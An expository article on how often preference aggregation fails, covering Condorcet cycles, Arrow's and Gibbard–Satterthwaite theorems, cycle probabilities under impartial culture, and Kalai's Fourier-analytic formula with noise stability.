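# Quantitative Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems and how often preference aggregation fails

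## Voting cycles, strategic voting and the two impossibility theorems

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. Its two best-known results are both negative. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, concerns rules that combine voters' rankings into a group ranking. When there are three or more alternatives, no such rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that almost every rule for picking one winner sometimes lets a voter get a better outcome by submitting a false ranking.

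Both theorems concern whether a rule can fail, not how often it does. They apply equally to a rule that fails in one election out of ten and to one that fails once in a hundred million years. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, economists and political scientists have tried to work out whether failures are common or rare. The question now also arises outside elections, for search engines that merge several rankings of web pages and for developers who train AI models on the pooled judgements of many people.

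There are n voters and k alternatives. Each voter ranks all k alternatives from best to worst, without ties, so there are k! possible rankings (six when k is 3). A profile is a list containing one ranking from each voter.

### Condorcet's cycle

Preference aggregation can fail under majority voting. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives a, b and c as follows, and the group chooses between each pair by majority. A plus sign means yes and a minus sign means no.

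| Voter | Ranking | a over b? | b over c? | c over a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | + | + | − |
| 2 | c, a, b | + | − | + |
| 3 | b, c, a | − | + | + |
| Majority | none | + | + | + |

Three voters can each rank a, b and c consistently, yet two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Whichever alternative the group adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

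Three voters are enough to produce a cycle, but Condorcet's first example had 60. In Barnett's translation in *The French Connection*, A beats B by 33 votes to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25, so a cycle does not require very close votes. Cycles did not much trouble Condorcet, who took them as a sign that the voters' opinions were uncertain. He pointed out that none can arise when more than half the voters rank the same candidate first, and he proposed resolving cycles by setting aside the weakest majorities.

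Mossel (2022), in *Probabilistic View of Voting, Paradoxes, and Manipulation*, writes every ranking of three alternatives as three plus or minus signs, as in the table, and most of the later mathematics depends on this encoding. Six of the eight possible strings correspond to the six rankings. The other two, + + + and − − −, are cycles. The first puts a over b, b over c and c over a, and the second reverses all three preferences. Condorcet had already made this count in words, finding two contradictory combinations out of eight. For four candidates, only 24 of the 64 combinations of pairwise verdicts form a ranking, and for five, only 120 of 1,024 do.

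Majority voting decides each column separately, so the group's three results can all be equal even though no voter submits an all-equal string.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority rule is only one way to choose between two alternatives. A committee could instead require two thirds of the votes for a change, or give the chair's vote extra weight. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow presented the three-voter cycle with disarmament, cold war and hot war as the alternatives, and asked whether some other method would avoid it while remaining acceptable in other ways.

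An acceptable rule meets four conditions. Its result is transitive, so if the group puts a above b and b above c, it also puts a above c. It respects unanimity, so when every voter ranks a above b, the group does too. It has no dictator, meaning a voter whose ranking the group copies at every profile. It also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, which means that the group's choice between a and b depends only on how each voter ranks a against b. A rule that satisfies IIA is a pairwise rule, because it decides each pair by a separate function of the votes on that pair. With three alternatives there are three such functions, f, g and h, one for each column of signs. The rule produces a cycle exactly when f, g and h all return the same sign.

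IIA is the least obvious of these conditions. Arrow's argument for it starts from an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their ballots. Arrow thought the officials should strike out the dead candidate's name and count what remains, and that the result among the living should not depend on whether the death came before or after polling day. The Borda count, which gives points by rank, fails this test. In Arrow's example, candidates get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to last place. Two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y, so x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y, whom all three voters rank below x, is removed and the remaining candidates get 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie at 7.

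Arrow's theorem is that with three or more alternatives, any rule that satisfies transitivity, IIA and unanimity is a dictatorship. Put the other way round, every pairwise rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator gives a non-transitive result at some profile. (The 1950 version had two conditions where unanimity now stands: that an alternative never suffers from rising in the voters' rankings, and that no pair has its order fixed in advance. Arrow later replaced both with the simpler one.)

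There is a short proof whose main step goes back to the economist Salvador Barberá. Mossel (2018), in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, rediscovered that step and wrote it out in signs. It uses pivotal voters. A voter is pivotal on a pair if the others can vote on that pair in a way that lets this voter decide the outcome.

Suppose that voter 1 is pivotal on a against b, and that a different voter, voter 2, is pivotal on b against c. Then one can write down a profile that produces a cycle:

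| Voter | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | y₁ | −y₁ |
| 2 | x₂ | open | −x₂ |
| Each other voter i | xᵢ | yᵢ | −xᵢ |

The first column contains votes x₂, x₃, … for which voter 1 decides a against b, with voter 1's own entry left open. The second column contains votes y₁, y₃, … for which voter 2 decides b against c, with voter 2's entry left open. In the third column, voter 1 has the opposite of y₁, and everyone else has the opposite of their sign in the first column. Every row now contains two opposite signs, so no row can be all-equal, whatever goes into the open entries, and every row is a genuine ranking. The third column is complete, so h returns a definite sign. Voter 1 can make f return that sign, and voter 2 can make g return it. All three functions then agree, and the group has a cycle.

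Majority rule with three voters gives an example of the recipe. Voter 1 decides a against b when voters 2 and 3 split, say + and −. Voter 2 decides b against c when voters 1 and 3 split, again say + and −. The third column becomes −, −, +, and its majority is −, so voter 1's sign in the first column and voter 2's sign in the second are both set to −. The rows are then (−, +, −), (+, −, −) and (−, −, +), which are the rankings b, a, c; a, c, b; and c, b, a. Majorities prefer b to a, c to b, and a to c, which is Condorcet's cycle in the opposite direction.

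Under unanimity each pair can go either way, so each pair has at least one pivotal voter. If the rule never produces a cycle, two different voters cannot be pivotal on two different pairs, so only one voter can affect the outcome. Unanimity ensures that the group follows this voter's ranking and not its reverse, so the voter is a dictator, which proves the theorem for three alternatives. With more than three, the same argument applies to every set of three, and sets that overlap in a pair must have the same dictator. Mossel valued the proof for being local, because it involves two voters and three alternatives at a time. This later made it possible to count bad profiles as well as to find one.

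Without unanimity, rules other than dictatorships can also avoid cycles. A rule can rank b last at every profile and order a and c by any method, such as majority vote, without ever producing a cycle. Nobody would want such a rule for a real choice among three options, but it has no dictator, and any attempt to measure how often pairwise rules fail has to account for it.

Another way to avoid cycles is to give up IIA. The Borda count ranks alternatives by their point totals, so its ranking cannot contain a cycle, but it violates IIA because removing a losing candidate can change the order of the others. Arrow acknowledged that his conditions were value judgements open to question. He defended IIA as one because he felt that people's tastes for unavailable alternatives should not affect the choice among the available ones.

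### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Many elections need only a winner, not a group ranking. A social choice function is a rule that takes a profile and returns one winner. The concern here is that voters may gain by misreporting their preferences. A profile is manipulable if some voter can submit a false ranking, with all other votes unchanged, and get a winner they truly prefer to the one their honest ranking would produce.

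Mossel's survey gives a small example of the Borda count with two voters and four candidates, using the same 4, 3, 2 and 1 points as before. Voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, and voter 2's true ranking is c, a, d, b. If both vote honestly, a wins with 7 points, while c gets 6, b gets 4 and d gets 3. Voter 2 would rather have c. If voter 2 submits c, d, b, a instead, c wins with 6 points, while a and b get 5 each and d gets 4. Voter 2 already ranked c first, but could still make c win by moving its strongest rival, a, from second place to last.

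Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that manipulability extends beyond the Borda count. Every social choice function that allows at least three alternatives to win and depends on more than one voter is manipulable at some profile. Gibbard's proof covers voting in which chance plays no part, and it uses a broader result about games. Unless the rules of a game are trivial, there are preferences for which at least one player has no strategy that is best whatever the others do.

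The theorem needs both of its exceptions. In a majority vote between two candidates, a voter never gains by voting for the one they like less. If a rule always elects voter 1's favourite, voter 1 has no reason to lie and nobody else has any influence. Mossel and Rácz (2018), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, give the complete list of rules under which no voter can gain by misreporting. Some elect one fixed voter's favourite from a fixed set of alternatives. The rest have exactly two possible winners, and a voter who moves one of the two up the ballot never causes it to lose.

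Manipulability is a fairly weak property, however. In the example, voter 2 has to know how voter 1 is voting. The theorem establishes that an opportunity to manipulate exists at some profile, but not that a voter would notice it or take it.

### How little the theorems guarantee

In 1950, Arrow wrote of the majority cycle that "the paradox need not occur", and claimed only that some patterns of preference produce one.

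Measuring how often a rule fails requires assigning a probability to each profile. The usual choice is impartial culture, in which each voter independently draws one of the k! rankings uniformly at random. All (k!)ⁿ profiles are then equally likely, and a rule's failure rate is the fraction of profiles at which it fails. Each of the two theorems guarantees only one bad profile, and therefore a failure rate of only 1 in (k!)ⁿ.

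With three alternatives and three voters, that probability is 1 in 216. With 20 voters it is 6⁻²⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁶. At that rate, a committee of 20 voting once a second would wait about 116 million years on average for a failure. Mossel (2018), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, accepts that if cycles were that rare, one could argue that Arrow's theorem does not hold in practice. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, similarly grant that the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out misreporting being rare enough to neglect.

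Rates of roughly this size do occur. Take a rule that elects voter 1's favourite at every profile except one, where it elects somebody else. This rule is not a dictatorship, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it. But with three alternatives and 20 voters, at most 58 of its 3.7 quadrillion profiles are manipulable. These are the exceptional profile and up to 57 others from which a single voter can reach it by misreporting. So no theorem can put a useful minimum on the failure rate of every rule that is not a dictatorship. It must also exclude rules that are close to dictatorships, as later theorems did for both cycles and misreporting. This exclusion matters little because, as Friedgut and colleagues observe, all the prominent voting rules are far from being dictatorships.

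Friedgut and colleagues point out that no quantitative theorem of this sort can hold for every distribution of votes, because one could always put all the probability on profiles where the rule behaves well. The impartial culture assumption draws votes uniformly, which describes a strange electorate, with no popular candidates and no left or right. Under this assumption, with three alternatives and a large electorate, about 8.8% of profiles contain a majority cycle, far more than the theorem guarantees. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, examined survey data from 253 elections in 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them.

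## 1952 to 2022: how often majority rule cycles when rankings are random

Pairwise majority voting, the method behind Condorcet's cycle, was the first rule whose failure rate anyone calculated. The calculations mostly assume impartial culture, meaning that rankings are uniformly random, and an odd number of voters, so that no pair of alternatives can tie.

### Three voters, counted by hand

Three voters and three alternatives make 6³ = 216 profiles. In the sign notation, each voter's row has one or two plus signs. For majorities to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, every column needs at least two plus signs, so the table needs at least six. Each of the three rows must therefore have exactly two plus signs and one minus sign. No two minus signs can share a column, because that column's majority would go the other way, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to place them.

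Six more profiles produce the cycle in the opposite direction, so the total is 12 out of 216, or 5.6%. In all 12, the voters hold the three rankings from Condorcet's example (a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b) in some order, or the reverse of each.

### Guilbaud's limit

With three alternatives, five voters can already produce 7,776 profiles. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a majority cycle approaches about 8.8%. The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud published this value in 1952 but did not explain his method. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) derives it from the correlation between a voter's preferences on different pairs.

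Of the six rankings, a > b > c and c > b > a give a voter the same sign in the columns for a against b and b against c, and the other four give opposite signs. If plus counts as 1 and minus as −1, the product of the two signs averages (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. This is also their correlation, because each sign has mean 0 and variance 1. It is negative because a voter who prefers a to b has put something above b, which makes b less likely to be above c. Any two of the three columns have the same correlation.

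The sum of each column over all n voters is the group's margin on that pair, and its sign gives the majority decision. By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent random quantities approximately follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. As n grows, the totals of two columns, divided by √n, approach a pair of normal variables whose correlation is still −1/3.

Two such variables behave like the projections of a randomly directed arrow onto two lines in the plane. The cosine of the angle between the lines equals the correlation, and the projections have opposite signs with probability equal to that angle divided by 180 degrees. For a correlation of −1/3, the angle is about 109.5 degrees, so the two majority decisions have opposite signs with probability 0.608 and the same sign with probability 0.392.

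It remains to get from two columns to three. If all three majority signs are equal, all three pairs of columns agree. Otherwise the signs split two to one and exactly one pair agrees. Let p be the probability of a cycle and q the probability that two given columns agree. The expected number of agreeing pairs is then both 3q and 3p + (1 − p), which gives p = (3q − 1)/2. (Gil Kalai later used an equivalent identity for rules other than majority.) In radians, q is 1 − arccos(−1/3)/π, and so

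p = 1 − 3·arccos(−1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.0877.

If the three majority decisions were independent, q would be 1/2 and the equation p = (3q − 1)/2 would give a 25% chance of a cycle, since two of the eight sign combinations are cycles. For a single voter, q is 1/3 and p is zero. A large electorate has a q of 0.392, so majority decisions keep some but not all of the consistency of the individual rankings. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, puts the probability of each of the six transitive outcomes at 15.2% and of each of the two cycles at 4.4%.

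### More voters do not remove the paradox

Under impartial culture, cycles become more common as the electorate grows. With three alternatives, the probability of a cycle is 5.6% for three voters, 6.9% for five, 7.5% for seven and 8.2% for fifteen. In 1974 the economist Jerry Kelly conjectured that, with three or more alternatives, a Condorcet winner always becomes less likely as voters join. Kim and Shin proved this for odd electorates, where each step adds two voters, in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* (2026). They also proved Kelly's conjecture that, with three or more voters, adding an alternative always makes a Condorcet winner less likely.

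Cycles persist in large electorates because, under impartial culture, no alternative has an underlying advantage for averaging to reveal. The expected margin on every pair is zero, and the actual margin is typically around √n. With a million voters, that is about 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the electorate. Every pairwise contest in a large electorate is therefore nearly tied, and three small margins are enough to form a cycle. The 8.8% figure describes an electorate split almost evenly on every pair at once, which would be very unusual in a national election.

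Electorates with an even number of voters n have the same limit but can produce exact ties. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* (Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, 2005) gives a rigorous proof that covers both odd and even n. By their estimate, two given candidates tie with probability at most about √(2/(πn)), which is 8% for 100 voters and vanishes as n grows. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) works out how fast a given candidate's chance of being the Condorcet winner approaches its limit. The main correction is proportional to 1/√n, with a coefficient that depends only on whether n is odd or even. For odd n, the coefficient is zero and the gap shrinks roughly like 1/n, so the figures for fifteen voters are already close to the limit.

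### More alternatives

With more than three alternatives, most papers calculate the probability that a Condorcet winner exists, meaning an alternative that beats all k − 1 rivals. A voter's preferences on a against b and on a against c have a correlation of +1/3, since a voter who ranks a above b has probably ranked a fairly high. For a large electorate, the probability that a beats every rival is therefore the probability that k − 1 normal variables, each pair with correlation 1/3, are all positive. Multiplying by k gives the probability that a Condorcet winner exists, because there can be only one.

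For four alternatives and any odd number of voters n, the probability of having no Condorcet winner is exactly twice the probability for three alternatives, a result that goes back to Robert May. From five alternatives onwards, the formulas contain integrals that researchers have had to evaluate numerically. The following probabilities of having no Condorcet winner come from calculations that Harrison-Trainor collected. The collection has no values for nine or ten alternatives with few voters.

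| Alternatives (k) | 3 voters | 7 voters | Limit for many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 21.5% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| 7 | 23.9% | 31.8% | 36.9% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 35.9% | 41.5% |
| 9 | – | – | 45.5% |
| 10 | – | – | 48.9% |

With ten alternatives, a large random electorate has no Condorcet winner almost half the time. If an alternative's nine contests were independent coin flips rather than positively correlated, a Condorcet winner would exist in only 10 out of 512 cases, or 2%, instead of 51%.

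### Three events that share a name

Writers use "Condorcet's paradox" for at least three events: a particular set of three alternatives forms a cycle, a cycle exists somewhere among the alternatives, or no Condorcet winner exists. These are the same event when there are three alternatives and an odd number of voters, but not when there are four or more alternatives, because a can beat every rival while b, c and d form a cycle.

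The probability that a particular triple cycles does not depend on k. A uniformly random ranking of ten alternatives puts any three of them in a uniformly random order, so Guilbaud's 8.8% still applies. A cycle exists somewhere exactly when at least one triple cycles. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle, and if a beats c, then a, c and d do. The same argument shortens any longer cycle. For large electorates, the rates are:

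| Alternatives (k) | A given triple cycles | No Condorcet winner | A cycle exists somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 17.5% | 26% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 25.1% | 47% |

For four alternatives, Harrison-Trainor finds that majority voting produces a complete ranking 74% of the time. In 8.5% of cases there is a Condorcet winner and the other three alternatives form a cycle. In another 8.5%, three alternatives form a cycle and all beat the fourth. In the remaining 9%, all four form a cycle.

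Cycles become more common as alternatives are added. Ten alternatives contain 120 triples, and with a large electorate an average of 10.5 of them are cyclic, yet there is still a Condorcet winner 51% of the time. With many alternatives, avoiding every cycle becomes almost impossible. In a random ranking, triples that share no alternatives are ordered independently. A set of 150 alternatives can be split into 50 such triples, and the probability that none of them cycles is 0.912⁵⁰, or about 1%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proved an exponential bound for a broader class of distributions, with AI responses as the alternatives.

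The relevant rate depends on the decision. A cycle among the losers matters to a committee that has to publish a full ranking, but not to one filling a single post. Arrow's transitivity condition rules out every cycle, so the figure to compare with his theorem for five alternatives is 47%, not 25%.

### Few voters and many alternatives

Elections usually have many voters and few candidates, but a hiring panel or a group of friends may have few voters and many options. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, uses the example of friends choosing a holiday rental from the many listed online. They would like a rental that no other would beat in a majority vote among them.

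In 1968 Mark Garman and Morton Kamien calculated the probability of a Condorcet winner for small cases. They conjectured that for any fixed number of voters greater than one, this probability falls to zero as the number of alternatives, k, grows. Frank DeMeyer and Charles Plott made the same conjecture from their own calculations. May proved it in 1971, with an upper bound proportional to 1/√k for any fixed number of voters from three up. For exactly three voters, May found the correct rate, about 2.78/√k. The correct rate for larger groups remained unknown for about fifty years.

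Sauermann found it for every odd n. When k is large, the probability of a Condorcet winner is close to

C · k^(−(n−1)/(n+1)),

where C is a constant that depends only on the number of voters. The exponent is −1/2 for three voters, −2/3 for five and −3/4 for seven, and it approaches −1 as the group grows. May's bound therefore had the right exponent for three voters, but was too generous for five or more.

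A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose each voter gives every alternative an independent random number between 0 and 1 and ranks the alternatives from smallest number to largest, which produces a uniformly random ranking. Suppose there are three voters, who give alternative a the numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃. A rival beats a if at least two voters give the rival a smaller number than they give a. When x₁, x₂ and x₃ are small, the probability of this is about x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

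Once a's numbers are fixed, the contests against different rivals are independent. For a to have a good chance of winning all k − 1 of them, its probability of losing any one must be no more than about 1/k. That mostly happens when all three of a's numbers are around 1/√k or smaller, which has a probability of about k^(−3/2). Any of the k alternatives could win, so the total probability of a winner is about k × k^(−3/2) = k^(−1/2). With n voters, a rival needs (n + 1)/2 of them to beat a, and the same reasoning gives Sauermann's exponent. An alternative can also win when a minority of the voters ranks it low, but this adds only a smaller term.

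With three voters, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls slowly as the number of options grows, and is still about 9% with 1,000 options and 3% with 10,000. The formula is inaccurate for short lists. For eight options it gives 98%, but the true probability is 73%. Sauermann does not expect real friends to lack a Condorcet winner this often, because some rentals are better than others and people who like one beach house tend to like other beach houses.

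If the number of voters goes to infinity first and the number of alternatives, k, grows afterwards, the probability of a Condorcet winner also falls to zero. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari gave a short proof of this and showed that the limiting values in the last column of the first table worsen with every added alternative. In *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, Pittel (2025) let both numbers grow together and obtained an upper bound on the probability that is only slightly larger than 1/k, plus a term that vanishes when there are far more than k⁴ voters. For 100 alternatives, that means far more than 100 million voters. Pittel leaves open whether fewer would be enough.

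### Counting tallies instead of profiles

Impartial culture makes every profile equally likely. But anonymous ballots reveal only a tally of how many voters submitted each ranking. In *Condorcet's Paradox and Anonymous Preference Profiles* (1976), Gehrlein and Fishburn calculated how often majorities cycle if every tally is equally likely, a model later known as impartial anonymous culture.

With three voters and three alternatives, there are 56 tallies. The 12 cyclic profiles produce only two of them, one for each direction of the cycle, because each cyclic tally covers six profiles that differ only in which voter holds which ranking. If all tallies are equally likely, the probability of the paradox is 2/56, or 3.6%, compared with 5.6% under impartial culture. Weighting tallies equally also makes agreement more likely, because a unanimous tally corresponds to a single profile.

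For three alternatives and any odd number of voters, Gehrlein and Fishburn found that the probability of a cycle is exactly

1 − (15/16) · (n + 3)² / ((n + 2)(n + 4)).

For three voters this gives the same 2/56. The probability rises with n towards 1/16, or 6.25%, so adding voters does not remove the paradox in this model either.

The two models describe very different large electorates. Under impartial culture, each of the six rankings is held by nearly a sixth of the voters. Even when a Condorcet winner exists, about a third of the voters rank it first, a third second and a third last. If all tallies are equally likely, the voters' rankings are not independent, and lopsided results are common. The share of voters who prefer a to b has a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, however large the electorate. A Condorcet winner is then the first choice of 53% of voters on average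 and the last choice of 20%. One in sixteen large electorates still cycles, so the paradox can occur in a large group without near-ties on every pair.

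## 2002 to 2010: Kalai's formula and why equal-power rules do no better than majority

Guilbaud's limit covers only majority voting, and another pairwise rule, such as one that counts votes by district, might produce fewer cycles. In *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*, Kalai (2002) found a formula for the probability of a cycle under any pairwise rule on three alternatives, assuming impartial culture.

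The formula is most useful for neutral rules, which treat all alternatives alike. In a neutral pairwise rule, one function f decides all three pairs, and f reverses its result when every voter reverses their vote, so f(−x) = −f(x). Majority voting with an odd number of voters is neutral, as are a dictatorship and a two-tier system in which each district votes by majority and the majority of districts wins. A rule that requires two thirds of the votes for a change is not neutral, because it favours the status quo.

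### A voting rule as a polynomial

Three-voter majority takes three signs and returns the one that occurs at least twice. The same function is a polynomial in the votes, with plus as 1 and minus as −1:

maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If all three votes are 1, this gives 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. If x₃ is −1 and the others are 1, it gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1. The other cases follow by symmetry.

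*Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2008) builds the polynomial from one block for each combination of votes. The block for (+, +, −) is (1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 · (1 − x₃)/2, which equals 1 at that combination and 0 at the other seven. Multiplying each block by the majority result for its combination and adding the eight products gives the polynomial above, after many terms cancel.

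Any function f of n votes can be written this way, as a sum with one term for each set S of voters. Each term is a coefficient, written f̂(S), times the product of the votes in S. This sum is the Fourier expansion of f. The coefficient is the share of vote combinations where f equals the product, minus the share where they differ. Three-voter majority agrees with voter 1 in six of the eight combinations, so voter 1's coefficient is 6/8 − 2/8 = ½. It agrees with the product x₁x₂x₃ in two, so that product's coefficient is 2/8 − 6/8 = −½.

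The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1. This follows from squaring the expansion and averaging over all vote combinations. The square of f is always 1, and every product of two different terms in the expansion averages to zero, which leaves only the squared coefficients. Each square f̂(S)² is therefore a share of 1, and this share is called the weight of f on S. W₁ is the total weight on single voters, W₂ is the total weight on pairs of voters, and so on; the subscript is called the level. Three-voter majority has W₁ = 3/4 and W₃ = 1/4. A dictatorship, f = xᵢ, has all its weight at level 1.

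### The formula

Let x, y and z be the columns of votes on a against b, b against c and c against a. The identity behind Guilbaud's limit, p = (3q − 1)/2, holds for any neutral rule, where p is the probability of a paradox and q is the probability that the decisions on two given pairs have the same sign. Let E be the average of f(x)f(y) over all profiles. The product is 1 when the two signs agree and −1 when they differ, so E = 2q − 1 and p = ¼ · (1 + 3E).

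To find E, substitute the Fourier expansion for f(x) and f(y) and multiply out. Each term pairs a set S from the first expansion with a set T from the second. Voters are independent, so the average of the term is a product of one factor per voter. A voter who belongs to only one of the two sets contributes a factor of 0, because a single vote is equally likely to be plus or minus. A voter who belongs to both contributes −1/3, the correlation between one voter's signs in two columns. Only the terms with S = T survive, and the result is Kalai's formula:

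p = ¼ · (1 + 3 · Σ (−1/3)^|S| · f̂(S)²),

where the sum runs over all sets S and |S| is the number of voters in S.

For three-voter majority, level 1 contributes 3/4 × (−1/3) = −1/4 to the sum, and level 3 contributes 1/4 × (−1/27) = −1/108. The sum is −7/27, so p = ¼ · (1 − 7/9) = 1/18. This matches the count of 12 cyclic profiles out of 216.

### Few cycles, nearly a dictator

A neutral rule has weight only at odd levels. Reversing every vote reverses f but does not change the product of an even number of votes. Each combination where f equals such a product therefore has a partner where it does not, and the coefficient is 0. Kalai's formula becomes

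p = ¼ · (1 − W₁ − W₃/9 − W₅/81 − …).

Weight at level 1 reduces the paradox probability the most. Weight at level 3 reduces it only a ninth as much, and weight at higher levels even less. Every neutral rule therefore has a paradox probability of at least ¼ · (1 − W₁ − (1 − W₁)/9) = (2/9) · (1 − W₁), the value it would have if all the weight outside level 1 were at level 3. So a neutral rule with paradox probability δ must have W₁ of at least 1 − 9δ/2.

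If δ is zero, then W₁ is 1 and f is a sum of single votes with coefficients aᵢ. When voter i switches, the sum changes by 2|aᵢ|. Since f only takes the values 1 and −1, it can change only by 0 or 2, so each aᵢ is 0, 1 or −1. Their squares add up to 1, so exactly one of them is not zero. The rule therefore either copies one voter's vote or reverses it, and unanimity excludes the second.

This proves Arrow's theorem for neutral rules. The argument uses impartial culture only for counting. Because every profile has a positive probability, a rule that never cycles is one with p = 0. TCSLib's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* formalises the argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It shows that, with three alternatives, a neutral rule that satisfies unanimity and never cycles is a dictatorship.

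For a rule that rarely cycles, W₁ is slightly below 1. In *Boolean functions whose Fourier transform is concentrated on the first two levels*, Friedgut, Kalai and Naor (2002) proved that if a neutral f has W₁ = 1 − ε, it differs from some dictator, or from a dictator's reverse, on a fraction of vote combinations that is at most a constant times ε. Together with Kalai's bound, this means that a neutral rule with paradox probability δ is within a constant times δ of a dictator or a reversed one.

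The proof in *FKN, first proof, rewritten* (Friedgut, Kalai and Naor, 2021) uses the level-1 part of f, the weighted sum ℓ = Σ f̂(i)xᵢ. The averages of ℓ² and fℓ are both W₁. Because f is always 1 or −1, the average of |ℓ| is at least W₁. The root-mean-square of ℓ is √W₁, so the ratio of the average of |ℓ| to the root-mean-square is at least √W₁, which is close to 1. This means that |ℓ| is almost the same for every combination of votes. But a sum of many small independent terms is approximately normal, and its ratio is only about √(2/π), or 0.798. One voter's term must therefore dominate the sum.

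An inequality that König, Schütt and Tomczak-Jaegermann published in 1999 makes this exact. Let m be the size of the largest voter coefficient divided by √W₁. Then the ratio is at most 0.798 + 0.202m, and so

√W₁ ≤ 0.798 + 0.202m.

Suppose a neutral rule cycles in one profile out of 1,000. Then W₁ is at least 1 − 0.0045 = 0.9955, and its square root is at least 0.9977. By the inequality, m is at least 0.989, so some voter has a coefficient of at least 0.986 in absolute value. Depending on the coefficient's sign, the group's decision on a pair matches either that voter's preference or its reverse in at least 99.3% of vote combinations.

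A group could reach so low a rate by letting voter 1 decide every pair unless all the other voters disagree. With five voters, voter 1's coefficient is 7/8 and each of the others has 1/8, so W₁ is 53/64. The remaining weight is 10/64 at level 3 and 1/64 at level 5. Kalai's formula gives a paradox probability of 25/648, or 3.9%, compared with 6.9% for a five-voter majority. With eleven voters it drops to 0.094%, but the result then matches voter 1's vote in 1,023 of every 1,024 vote combinations. In this family of rules, the paradox probability and the distance from dictatorship become almost equal as the number of voters grows. The theorem's constant could improve, but no bound can shrink faster than δ.

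For functions with a given average, *On Average Distance, Level-1 Fourier Weight, and Chang's Lemma* (2025) gives a sharper version of the Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem.

### Rules that give every voter equal power

Kalai also considered rules that give no voter a special position. Under such a rule, for any two voters, some reshuffling of the electorate puts one in the other's place and leaves the rule unchanged. Majority voting qualifies, and so does a two-tier system with districts of equal size.

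All single-voter coefficients in such a rule are equal. Call their common value c. Then n · c is the average of f(x) times the vote total x₁ + … + xₙ, which cannot exceed the average size of that total. For a large electorate, the average size is about √(2n/π). Hence c is at most about √(2/(πn)), and W₁ = nc² is at most about 2/π, or 0.637. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, connects this limit on W₁ to Kalai's result: with W₁ at 2/π, the bound (2/9) · (1 − W₁) gives a minimum paradox probability of 8.08%. (Very small groups can go lower, as three-voter majority does with 5.6%.)

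This bound does not require equal power. When no voter has a large coefficient, m in the inequality above is close to 0, so W₁ again cannot be much more than 2/π. *A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp $\pi/2$ Theorem* (2026) improves the error term when the coefficients are small but not zero.

Majority voting reaches the limit of 2/π, but its paradox probability is 8.77%, above the bound of 8.08%. A rule could meet the bound only if all its remaining weight were at level 3, and majority has some at higher levels. This left open whether another equal-power rule might do slightly better, but Kalai conjectured that none does in a large electorate.

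### Noise stability

The answer came from studying how well a voting rule withstands errors in the count. Imagine an election between two candidates in which everyone votes at random and a faulty machine misrecords each vote with probability ε, independently of the others. The noise stability of f is the probability that the recorded votes elect the same winner as the true votes, minus the probability that they elect the other candidate. Let ρ = 1 − 2ε, the correlation between a true vote and its record. The calculation behind Kalai's formula then gives

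Stab_ρ(f) = Σ ρ^|S| · f̂(S)².

The average of f(x)f(y) in Kalai's formula is thus the noise stability at ρ = −1/3. A neutral rule has weight only at odd levels, so changing the sign of ρ just changes the sign of the sum. Its paradox probability is therefore

p = ¼ · (1 − 3 · Stab_⅓(f)).

A correlation of 1/3 corresponds to a machine that gets a third of the votes wrong. The better a neutral rule preserves the true winner under that much error, the less often it produces a cycle. For large electorates:

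| Neutral rule | Wrong winner when a third of votes are wrong | Paradox probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 33.3% | 0% |
| Majority | 39.2% | 8.8% |
| Majority of many large, equal districts | 43.1% | 14.6% |
| Parity (product of all votes, n odd) | 50% | 25% |

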